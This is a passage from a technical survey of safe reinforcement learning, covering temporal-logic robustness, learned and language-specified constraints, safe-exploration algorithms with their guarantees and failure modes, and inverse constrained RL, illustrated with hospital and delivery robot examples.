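| Margin for the bed rule | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Distance to station | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Margin for the station rule | −5.0 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The bed rule's score is its worst margin, 0.2, and the station rule's score is its best, 0.6. The whole formula takes the smaller score, 0.2. According to *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a run satisfies the formula if the score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes the size of the score as roughly how far the run could shift before the verdict changed. Here every distance could be wrong by almost 0.2 m without changing the verdict.

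The graded score helps learning. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that maximised the probability of satisfying a formula with agents that maximised expected robustness. In two simulated robot navigation tasks, the agents that maximised expected robustness did better on both measures.

This won't necessarily happen in other tasks, because an average can hide failures here too. A policy that scores 1.0 in 90% of runs and −0.1 in the rest has a higher average than one that scores 0.2 in every run. The minimum also leaves out most of the run. In the table, only the bed margin at step 2 affects the score, so stopping closer to the station doesn't raise it. If one rule is in metres and another in degrees, the designer has to decide how many degrees should count as much as one metre.

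### Rules without a deadline

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for many LTL rules, no number of samples is enough to guarantee that an agent learns a near-optimal policy. They call a rule learnable if some algorithm, with probability at least $1-\delta$, finds a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The algorithm must do so in every finite environment, for every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, with a number of samples polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. A rule is learnable in this sense exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

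Their proof uses a pair of environments that are hard to tell apart. In hospital terms, a contaminated robot is stuck on a ramp between the station and ward B, and all it can do is hold itself with one of two brakes. At each step, one brake slips with probability $p$ and lets the robot roll to the station. The other slips with the same probability and lets it roll into ward B. Over unlimited time, the right brake satisfies the ward rule with probability one and the wrong brake breaks it with probability one. Until the robot has seen a slip, it can only guess which brake is which. To guess wrong with probability at most $\delta$, it needs at least

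$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$, this is 16 samples at $p = 0.1$, 1,609 at $p = 0.001$ and about 1.6 million at $p = 10^{-6}$. Since $p$ is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. The theorem covers algorithms that can sample any action in any state, so better exploration doesn't help. When Yang, Littman and Carbin tested published algorithms with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as $p$ fell.

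The theorem applies to "eventually reach the station", "never enter ward B" and the ward rule. It does not contradict the convergence proofs of Yu and colleagues and of Wagner and colleagues for state-wise constraints, because those guarantee success only in the limit, not after a known number of samples. An agent may still learn a good policy in a particular hospital, but nobody can say in advance when it will have done so.

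The limit doesn't apply to rules with a deadline. If the ward rule applies to one eight-hour shift, with one step per second, a brake with $p = 10^{-6}$ causes a violation in only 2.8% of shifts. A designer who accepts $\epsilon = 0.03$ doesn't need to know which brake it is. Larger slip probabilities cause violations in more shifts, but the slips also appear sooner.

The other workarounds weaken the guarantee or add assumptions. Yang, Littman and Carbin cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that works for rules without a deadline if the user supplies the smallest transition probability in the environment. Another, by Ashok and colleagues, runs for a set time and returns the $\epsilon$ it has reached, which may be 1 and so guarantee nothing. Other algorithms relax the meaning of the formula, much as discounting does for rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin conjecture that such relaxed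 rules are learnable, but the agent then optimises something slightly different from the rule the designer wrote.

### Rules that nobody can write down

People can often recognise bad driving without being able to define it. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, therefore learn the rule from trajectories with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". "Non-Markovian" means that safety depends on the history as well as the present state and action. A recurrent neural network reads the run and keeps a summary $h_t$ of its history, which plays the part of the automaton's memory. At each step it outputs a probability $p_t$, and the product of these is the predicted probability that the run is safe:

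$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = \prod_t p_t, \qquad -\ln \Pr(\text{safe}) = \sum_t \big(-\ln p_t\big).$$

The second form divides the blame for a bad run among its steps. If the probabilities for four steps are 0.98, 0.98, 0.125 and 0.92, the costs are 0.02, 0.02, 2.08 and 0.08, so the third step gets nearly all the blame. Nobody labels that step, so the network has to learn from many runs which behaviour occurs mainly in the unsafe ones.

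The costs add up, so a Lagrangian method can limit their sum. To make at least a fraction $d$ of runs safe, Low and Kumar require the expected sum to be at most $-\ln d$. By Jensen's inequality, this is enough to meet the target according to the model, but it is stricter than necessary. With $d = 0.9$, the limit is 0.105. If the model assigns safe runs a probability of being safe of 1 and unsafe runs 0.001, each unsafe run costs 6.9, and the limit allows only 1.5% of runs to be unsafe instead of 10%.

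In their tests, the hidden rules concerned recent behaviour. For example, a simulated walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a threshold, and a car could be outside a safety zone for at most 15% of the last 20 steps. For each task, a script labelled about 400,000 trajectories from an unconstrained agent's training, and the network classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly. The target was for 90% of runs to be safe, and the resulting policies reached good returns while respecting the rules. Policies without access to $h_t$ did worse on three tasks. The stricter constraint was useful, since a variant that used the exact constraint missed the target on all seven of the main tasks.

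Labeling 400,000 runs by hand would be impractical for a hospital. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) reduces the number to a few thousand by requesting labels only for runs where the model's predicted cost is most uncertain. It assumes that a violation is permanent and adds labels at checkpoints within a run. If a run is labeled acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable up to step 40, the violation happened between those steps.

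They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks where a run was acceptable if its total cost stayed within 25. The method was given neither the cost nor the limit. Its average cost was below 25 on every task, while a simpler network meant to learn the cost and the limit exceeded 25 on seven. The table compares the checkpoint version with one that received a single label at the end of each run, and with a Lagrangian method that was given the true cost.

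| Task | True cost known: return | Cost | Checkpoint labels: return | Cost | One final label: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,313 | 14.4 | 2,885 | 19.5 | 2,519 | 16.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,008 | 2.1 | 2,373 | 22.4 | 1,530 | 50.8 |
| Ant, run | 684 | 25.4 | 591 | 21.4 | 518 | 26.6 |
| Car, run | 578 | 22.0 | 568 | 23.3 | 511 | 6.2 |

With only a final label, the half-cheetah's average cost was twice the limit, so locating the violation was evidently a large part of the problem. The comparison isn't exactly matched, because the checkpoint version used between 2,749 and 8,832 labelled runs on these tasks, while the final-label version used 5,000. The average cost also doesn't show whether 90% of runs were acceptable, which was the target.

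Real labels contain mistakes. Low and colleagues describe their method as robust to moderate noise, and it was on most of the four tasks they tested. On the one-legged hopper, however, with 1,000 labelled runs, the average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 when 5% of labels were wrong, and to 49.0 at 20%. In a separate test with human labels, a person watched 100 runs of the half-cheetah per training seed and marked those in which it fell within 150 steps. The trained policies stayed upright in 67% of evaluation runs (20 of 30, with ten for each of three seeds), compared with 50% (15 of 30) for an earlier method.

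### Rules in plain language

A designer who doesn't know temporal logic could write the rule in English. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) trained one network to translate a sentence into a representation of forbidden states and another to choose actions using that representation. On their benchmark, HazardWorld, the agent earned up to 11 times the reward of existing methods with 1.8 times fewer violations.

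*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to rules about whole runs, such as "Don't touch lava after you touch grass". One encoder turns the rule's text into a vector, and another does the same for the run so far. Training pulls the two vectors together at the step where the run breaks the rule and pushes them apart at earlier steps. When their similarity passes a threshold, the agent receives a cost of 1. Another network assigns smaller costs to the steps that lead up to a violation.

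They wrote more than 200 rules and tested them in a grid world and a robot navigation task. Agents trained on the predicted costs had violation rates up to four times lower than agents trained on the true cost. The true cost arrived only at the moment of violation, when the episode ended, whereas a network spread the predicted cost over earlier steps. Without that network, the advantage mostly disappeared, so the gain came from earlier feedback rather than from identifying violations more accurately.

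### When the policy leaves the training data

A learned classifier is reliable only on runs that resemble its training data, and training a policy against it changes the runs. Suppose that every contaminated robot in the labelled runs entered ward B through the main door. The classifier may learn to penalise using the door instead of entering the ward. A policy trained to maximise reward then learns to use the service door, where the predicted cost is zero. The classifier is still 99% accurate on the old data, but the robot now breaks the rule in every run. Ordinary exploration would find such a gap only by accident, whereas maximising reward pushes the policy towards any gap that lets it earn more reward.

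The classifiers of Low and Kumar and of Dong and colleagues stay fixed while the policy trains, so neither classifier can correct such an error. When Dong and colleagues applied theirs to a new grid world without further training, violations stayed about as low as with the true cost. This suggests that the classifier can transfer to a new layout, though the task was much the same.

The later method of Low and colleagues collects labels on the current policy's runs and retrains on a mixture of old and new data. This should close the service-door gap if somebody labels a run that uses the door. But the method chooses which runs to label by the spread of its predictions, which Low and colleagues distinguish from a measure of epistemic uncertainty. When the predictions are confidently wrong, they have little spread, so the method may never select the runs where a label would help most. Also labelling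 a few runs at random would guard against this.

Large pretrained models don't remove the problem. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to score driving scenes against descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". This score supplements the simulator's cost. In the hardest driving setting, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but the paper warns that a policy can also lower its cost by making less progress. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) argues that a frozen score of this kind measures its collection of captions rather than the hazard.

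Retraining carries its own risk, because the classifier needs examples from both sides of the boundary to learn where it lies. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can produce unsafe runs early in training. They suggest collecting the first labels in simulation, or adding a safety filter for hazards that can be specified.

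## Exploring without violations while learning

An algorithm that needs examples of violations has to let some happen. Safe exploration prohibits violations from the first policy onward, which requires some advance knowledge, as Ding and colleagues pointed out.

Suppose a robot stands in front of an unmarked door in one of two buildings. The buildings are identical except that the door leads to the office in the first and to an empty lift shaft in the second. The robot observes the same things in both until it tries the door, so any learning algorithm is equally likely to ever try it in either building. If the algorithm must limit falls to at most 1% of training runs in the second building, it will also find the office in at most 1% of runs in the first, however long it trains.

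The agent therefore needs some link between the actions it has tried and those it has not. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that once an agent has found the largest region it can show to be safe, the region can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it. They conclude that safe exploration needs some form of continuity. Most methods combine several of these assumptions:

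| Assumption | Example | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Known safe start | The mail room is safe | A place to take the first measurements |
| Smoothness | The floor's grip changes by at most 0.2 per metre | Knowledge about places near a measurement |
| Rough model | Each move ends within half a metre of the predicted spot | A range of outcomes for an untried action |
| Backup policy | Following the wall back to the mail room is safe | A way to continue after an untried action |

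### How a certified set grows

The certified set contains the states that the agent has shown to be safe. Suppose a robot may only drive where its wheels have a grip of at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. At its starting point it measures 0.8, with an error of at most 0.1, so the true grip is at least 0.7. If grip changes by at most 0.2 per metre, it cannot fall to 0.2 in less than

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.1 - 0.2}{0.2} = 2.5 \text{ m}.$$

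The robot can therefore certify every position within 2.5 m before visiting any of them. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, state the general rule. A state $s$ passes if some state $s'$ that has already passed satisfies

$$\ell(s') - L\,\mathrm{dist}(s,s') \ge q,$$

where $\ell(s')$ is a lower bound on the safety value at $s'$, $q$ is the required value, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the safety value can change.

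New measurements extend the set. Suppose the grip along a corridor actually falls by 0.1 per metre and every reading is exact, though the robot still allows for an error of 0.1. At 2.5 m it reads 0.55 and certifies the next 1.25 m as safe. The next extensions are about 0.63 m and 0.31 m, and the set approaches 5 m without passing it. The floor is safe up to 6 m, but between 5 m and 6 m the robot could not rule out a grip below 0.2 even if it measured there.

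SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, estimates the safety value with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is small near measurements and larger far from them. SafeMDP sends the agent to the most uncertain of the certified states where a high measurement would certify new states as safe. An agent that maximised entropy would instead spread its visits evenly across states.

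SafeMDP works in finite environments with known, deterministic transitions. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it certifies the whole safely reachable region to a chosen precision without visiting an unsafe state. They tested it on digital terrain models, with a simulated rover exploring an unknown map.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) leaves out the explicit Lipschitz constant and certifies a state directly from the Gaussian process's confidence bound. The model's length scale then encodes the smoothness assumption by determining how quickly predictions grow uncertain with distance from a measurement.

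### A way back

A robot can get stuck even in a place where it has good grip. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore allowed only policies that let the agent recover from any state it visits. According to Turchetta and colleagues, this method solves a large linear program at every step, which is slow even for small environments. Their own algorithm, SafeMDP, checks whether a state is safe separately from whether the agent can get back from it, which takes less computation.

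SafeMDP visits a new state only if the state is certified, is reachable in one step from the states already approved for visits, and has a path back to those states through certified states only. This last condition is called returnability. Skalse and Abate objected that an ordinary reward cannot express such requirements without detailed knowledge of the environment. SafeMDP has that knowledge because it assumes that the transitions are known.

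Suppose the robot can roll down a ramp but can't climb it, and the only way back from the bottom is through a service corridor. If the robot has certified the bottom of the ramp as safe but not the corridor, SafeMDP keeps it at the top. If it can certify the corridor only with measurements from the bottom, it never goes down, even if the whole route is safe.

Returnability is a stricter requirement than remaining in the feasible set. A robot that enters a large, safe hall through a one-way door can stay out of the unsafe set forever, but it can't return. SafeMDP keeps the robot out of the hall so that the robot never ends up in a state without a certified action.

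### Stopping before a violation

SafeMDP maps the safe region but does not maximise a reward. SNO-MDP (Wachi and Sui, 2020) also estimates safety with a Gaussian process and expands the certified safe set, then maximises reward inside it. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) object in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with such safety guarantees rely on strong assumptions, such as known deterministic transitions, and are hard to combine with deep reinforcement learning.

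Their own algorithm, MASE, doesn't need to know the transitions. It estimates the cost of each action, $\mu(s,a)$, and an error bound, $\Gamma(s,a)$, that holds for all states and actions with probability at least $1-\delta$. At step $t$, with a cost limit of $b_t$, MASE allows only actions that satisfy

$$\mu(s_t,a) + \Gamma(s_t,a) \le b_t.$$

If no action qualifies, an emergency stop ends the episode and returns the agent to its starting state. MASE then penalises the action that led to the dead end by $c/\min_a \Gamma(s_{t+1},a)$, where $c$ is a positive constant.

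For example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and the robot enters a state with two actions, whose estimated costs are $0.5 \pm 0.1$ and $0.7 \pm 0.05$. Both could exceed the limit, so the robot stops, and MASE penalizes the previous action by $c/0.05 = 20c$. If both error bounds were 0.5, as they might be early in training, the penalty would be only $2c$. A smaller penalty makes sense early on because many early stops are false alarms. MASE also recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve.

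Wachi and colleagues prove that MASE satisfies every per-step limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. The penalties also leave the optimal policy unchanged if the error bounds are small enough, $c$ is large enough, and the optimal policy always stays below the limit by some fixed margin.

In two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, MASE kept the total cost of every episode within a limit of 20, even during training. Sootla and colleagues' method, which adds the remaining budget to the state, exceeded the limit in some episodes. Constrained Policy Optimization and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it repeatedly. After training, MASE earned less reward than the other methods. Wachi and colleagues attribute this partly to stops that cut exploration short.

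These tests provide little evidence of how well MASE predicts hazards. The per-step limit was the remaining budget, and a step could cost at most 1, so MASE allowed every action as long as at least 1 unit remained. A rule that ended the episode when less than 1 unit remained would also have stayed within the budget.

The main assumption is that the emergency stop works from every state. This is easy to satisfy in a simulator that can reset, but a car travelling at 20 m/s, 24 m from a wall, has no action that works as an emergency stop. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn a policy for returning to the start, but leave this to future work.

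### Certifying whole policies

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, use a learned model of the environment to certify policies instead of states or actions. The cost function is known, but the dynamics are not. From the data so far, the algorithm, ActSafe, estimates the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. This gives a set $\mathcal{M}$ of plausible models. The practical version of ActSafe allows a policy only if its expected total cost is within the limit under all of them:

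$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi,f) \le d.$$

Suppose $d = 25$ and three plausible models predict costs of 12, 18 and 27 for a policy. The average is 19, but ActSafe rejects the policy because the third prediction exceeds $d$. If more data change the predictions to 14, 17 and 21, it accepts the policy.

To obtain such data, ActSafe first ignores the reward and chooses the allowed policy whose runs visit the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data it needs to certify the best policy.

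As et al. prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe tries has an expected total cost within the limit. Single runs can still exceed the limit because it applies to the expected cumulative cost. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a reliable estimate of the model's error and at least one policy known to be safe. The number of episodes that guarantees a near-optimal policy grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

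In tests on a pendulum and on a pole attached to a cart, with Gaussian processes as models, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with only the average prediction incurred costs, but it later earned more reward.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe trained an ensemble of neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It violated the constraints much less than three other methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. But the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without any safety requirement, because a network with random weights can't predict danger. The tests therefore show only that learning was safer after this initial period.

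In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) criticise ActSafe's first phase because the agent may perform very badly while it ignores the reward. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious backup policy, for example one trained in a simulator. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over.

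Suppose the budget is 25 with no discounting, the robot has incurred a cost of 9, and the pessimistic estimate is 12. The total is 21, so the robot may take the proposed action. If it had incurred 14, the total would be 26 and it would have to follow the backup policy. SOOPER can therefore try actions that the backup policy would avoid, as long as enough budget remains to recover.

Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof requires a very good backup policy, one whose expected cost from every state is no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. They report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than other methods in simulation, and they also tested it on real hardware.

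### Where exploration stalls

On the slippery corridor, the certified set approached 5 m in smaller and smaller steps. If the robot can stop only at positions half a metre apart, it gets stuck at 4.5 m, because its reading there certifies only the next 25 cm. If the designer assumes grip can change by 0.4 per metre instead of 0.2, the robot gets stuck at 3.5 m. With an assumed rate of 1.2 per metre, it never leaves the starting point. All three assumed rates are valid upper bounds on the true rate of 0.1, but the larger ones leave more of the safe floor unexplored.

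Yang and colleagues describe exploration as stopping at an equilibrium between an uncertain model and a feasible zone. The uncertain model gives the possible next states for every state and action. The feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that keep the agent safe whichever of these next states occurs. Each pair in the zone must start from an allowed state, and every possible next state must have at least one action that is also in the zone.

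In each round, the SEE algorithm finds the largest zone under the current model and explores it fully, so the true outcome replaces the list of possible outcomes for each pair inside. For pairs outside the zone, it then removes outcomes that would require the environment to change faster than the assumed Lipschitz constant allows. Removing outcomes can enlarge the zone in the next round. In a finite environment, the process ends when neither the zone nor the model changes.

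Suppose a robot has learned that "forward" takes it from tile 3 to tile 4, and the assumed constant is 1.5. Tile 4 is one tile from tile 3, so "forward" from tile 4 must end within 1.5 tiles of the earlier outcome, which was tile 4. The robot must therefore end on tile 3, 4 or 5. If the initial model also allowed tile 6, where the stairs begin, SEE can remove that outcome. If the robot can stand still safely on tiles 3, 4 and 5, "forward" from tile 4 joins the feasible zone.

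Yang and colleagues tested SEE on an object that moves along a line, with whole-number positions and speeds. The true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. They ran SEE with different assumed constants, and the table shows how much of the largest zone under the true dynamics each run found.

| Assumed constant | Rounds until exploration stopped | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
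| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Raising the constant from 1.90 to 2.00 made nearly the whole zone unreachable. The initial knowledge mattered as much. SEE started with an exact model of a small region, and when Yang and colleagues reduced that region's radius in the state space from 2 to 1, the reachable share fell from 100% to 0.44%.

On a pendulum, SEE found 52% of the true zone with the default settings. Yang and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium may itself be smaller than the true zone, or that SEE may stop before reaching the equilibrium because it uses a simplified test to remove outcomes. An exact test would require solving an NP-hard problem. On a third task, where a unicycle had to avoid an obstacle, SEE found 96% of the true zone. Yang and colleagues report no constraint violations in the experiments, but all three tasks are small and deterministic.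 Their upper bound on the time needed to update the model grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs.

### Per-step limits in linear models

If cost follows a formula with a few unknown numbers, we can estimate the cost of strong actions from data on milder ones. Suppose a robot's cost is its speed multiplied by an unknown number, and the limit at every step is 0.4. If slow driving gives an estimate of $0.55 \pm 0.1$ for the number, the robot can certify speeds up to $0.4/0.65 \approx 0.62$. When the estimate improves to $0.50 \pm 0.02$, the robot can certify speeds up to 0.77, close to the fastest safe speed of 0.8 if the true number is 0.5.

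*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies environments where rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in $m$ known features of the state and action. The paper measures performance by regret, the total return the agent loses during learning compared with the best safe policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

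The agent must know a safe action in every state. Roknilamouki and colleagues base this requirement on a theorem by Shi and colleagues (2023), which shows that without it, regret grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes. The requirement also means that the agent can't enter a state like the doomed car's, where no action is safe.

The simpler case is a star-shaped set of actions, which means that the agent can move from any action towards the known safe action in a straight line through feature space without leaving the set. A speed range from 0 to 1 with 0 as the safe action is an example. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps with a per-step limit $\tau$, regret is then at most of order

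$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)\, m^{3/2} H^2 \sqrt{K},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With high probability, the agent also never violates the limit. A smaller $\tau$ makes the bound weaker.

Amani and colleagues published a similar result in 2021, but Roknilamouki and colleagues found an error in the proof, which used a result for agents that always choose from the same actions. Under a learned constraint, the certified actions change with the data, which can also change the value of a state. The corrected bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\tau)}$.

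Many real action sets have gaps. A car merging into traffic can go slowly and let another car pass, or accelerate and merge first, but a speed in between causes a collision. Suppose the available speeds are 0 to 0.33 and 0.67 to 1, and faster is better. If the highest speed the agent can certify as safe falls from 0.67 to 0.66, its best speed drops to 0.33. Without the gap, it would drop by only 0.01. The proof for star-shaped sets fails with such jumps, because slightly different estimates can lead to very different values.

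The 2025 algorithm for sets with gaps first has the agent try, in each state, random actions whose features are a small distance $\epsilon$ from those of the known safe action. These actions are all safe because cost is linear and $\epsilon$ is below $\tau/\sqrt{m}$. Trying them makes the cost estimate accurate enough to prevent sudden changes in the certified set, and the agent then begins to pursue reward. From then on, regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

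The proof relies on two local conditions. Actions must exist in every direction around the known safe action, within the space that the linear model allows. Near the cost limit, the agent must also be able to move any action slightly towards the safe one. The set of actions can have gaps elsewhere without affecting the proof.

The theorem also requires a very long first phase. With four features and a per-step limit of 0.2, this phase must last at least about 1.3 million episodes, even if the measurements contain no noise. In a simulated merging task, 2,000 episodes were enough for regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The car never violated its lane-keeping constraint, but a separate trained module prevented collisions, so the agent did not have to learn collision avoidance safely.

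MASE also has a regret bound, for a broader class of models that includes logistic ones. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but it covers only the episodes after the cost estimates become accurate. MASE uses the emergency stop in place of the known safe action.

### When the assumptions are wrong

If the Lipschitz constant is set too large, the robot avoids areas that are actually safe, but setting it too small causes violations. Suppose the robot assumes that grip changes by at most 0.2 per metre, but a wet patch makes it fall by 0.4 per metre. After its first reading of 0.8, the robot certifies everything within 2.5 m as safe, although the grip drops below 0.2 after 1.5 m. If it drives straight to the edge of the certified set to take its next measurement, it enters the unsafe area on the way.

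An error bound that is too small has the same effect. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 instead of the assumed 0.1, a reading of 0.8 guarantees a grip of only 0.5, enough to certify 1.5 m. The robot instead certifies 2.5 m, where the grip could be zero.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a large Lipschitz constant and lowering it gradually until exploration makes progress, but never below the true value. A designer who needs this advice doesn't know the true value, which Yang and colleagues suggest estimating from the steepest changes in recorded data. But if all the data come from dry floors, the estimate will be too low for ice, and the robot can't safely collect data on ice beforehand.

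A wrong model does not always lead to a violation. Yang and colleagues show that SEE remains safe if the worst outcome in its model is at least as dangerous as what actually happens. For example, the model might predict that a robot slides up to three tiles towards the stairs, when it actually slides sideways into a harmless alcove. The robot is then no less safe than predicted. Nobody can verify this condition for an untried action without already knowing its result.

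*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) includes an optional factor of at least 1 that multiplies the model's variance. A factor of 4 doubles the standard deviation, so the controller leaves more room for error. But the safety condition is a soft constraint, which the controller can violate, with a penalty, when no action satisfies it.

In the guarantees for MASE, ActSafe and SOOPER, the probability $\delta$ applies to the whole of training. With $\delta = 0.05$, the error bounds may fail in up to one training run in twenty, and the theorems then place no limit on the number of violations in that run. By contrast, under a chance constraint that allows 5% of episodes to fail, a designer can expect about 50 failures in a thousand episodes.

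## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Safe exploration requires a limit that someone can state. An operator who steers the delivery robot by remote control may always take the back corridor because the landing is dangerous, without writing that rule down. Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, tries to recover the rule from the operator's demonstrations.

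The landing route earns a reward of 9 and the corridor 8.1, so an operator who cared only about fast deliveries would take the landing. The operator took the corridor ten times in a row, which suggests that something rules out the landing.

But a state that no demonstration visits may also just be unrewarding. The operator never drives into the cellar because it isn't on the way to the office. To treat the cellar differently from the stairs, the learner has to know what the operator was trying to achieve. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why algorithms in this field usually assume that the reward is known. If the assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rule is wrong too. For example, if the operator takes the corridor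 to chat with a colleague there, a learner that doesn't know this may infer that the stairs are forbidden.

### How much ten runs prove

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume a deterministic environment and an expert who usually, but not always, picks a good trajectory:

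$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau} e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau).$$

Here $C$ is a set of forbidden state-action pairs, $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids all of them and 0 otherwise, $R(\tau)$ is the total reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a more consistent expert. If none of $N$ independent demonstrations touches $C$, their rewards are the same with and without the constraint, and only $Z$ changes. Therefore

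$$\frac{P(\text{demonstrations} \mid C)}{P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{no constraint})} = \Big(\frac{Z(\varnothing)}{Z(C)}\Big)^N = \Big(\frac{1}{1-p}\Big)^N,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the unconstrained model passes through $C$.

Suppose 30% of trajectories under the model pass through a certain cell, and none of ten demonstrations does. Forbidding the cell removes those trajectories and makes each of the others $1/0.7$ times as likely, so the likelihood of the ten demonstrations rises by a factor of $0.7^{-10} \approx 35$. If only 1% of trajectories pass through the cell, ten demonstrations give a factor of 1.1, and it takes about 355 to reach 35. In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because the agent would hardly ever have made that move without the ban.

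The probability that the cell is forbidden also depends on the designer's prior belief. If the designer believes beforehand that 1% of such cells are forbidden, the factor of 35 from ten demonstrations raises the probability to only 26%, while twenty demonstrations raise it to 93%.

Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraint sets are equally likely beforehand, so they choose between sets by likelihood alone. But forbidding one more unvisited state never lowers the likelihood. Without further restrictions, the best fit therefore forbids everything that the demonstrations don't contain. Their algorithm avoids this by adding one ban at a time, on a state, an action or a feature such as "wet floor". It picks the ban that removes the most remaining probability, and it stops when the next one would barely improve the fit, as measured by KL divergence. Two bans chosen this way remove at least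 75% of the probability that the best pair would remove. With more bans, the share is still at least 63%.

The stopping threshold matters a great deal when data are scarce. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fitted the grid data closely, but many of them were false. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but also marked three cells that were not part of it. The algorithm requires every demonstration to obey the rule, so a single run across the landing makes the likelihood of a ban on crossing it zero, however many other runs avoid the landing.

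### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

Checking states one by one is impractical when states are continuous. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of bans with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

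where $\pi$ is the policy that the model predicts under the present constraint. The first term raises $\zeta$ where the expert goes, and the second lowers it where the policy goes. Where both go equally often, the terms cancel.

Training alternates between using a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy that collects the known reward while keeping the cost $1-\zeta$ below a small limit, and updating $\zeta$ with the gradient above. Suppose the delivery building has a third route, through a loading bay, that is slower than the landing but faster than the corridor. In the first round, the policy crosses the landing, the operator's runs don't, and $\zeta$ falls there. In the second round, the policy tries the loading bay, and $\zeta$ falls there too. In the third, it takes the corridor, like the operator, and the updates stop. Neither the policy nor the operator enters the cellar, so the network's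 output there isn't based on any data from the cellar.

Training a new policy for every update of $\zeta$ would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse old runs and weight each step by the ratio of the new $\zeta$ to the old. A step whose $\zeta$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 gets a weight of 0.5. The algorithm collects new runs when the KL divergence between the old policy and the one implied by the new constraint grows too large. An extra term in the objective favours values of $\zeta$ near 1 to discourage unnecessary constraints.

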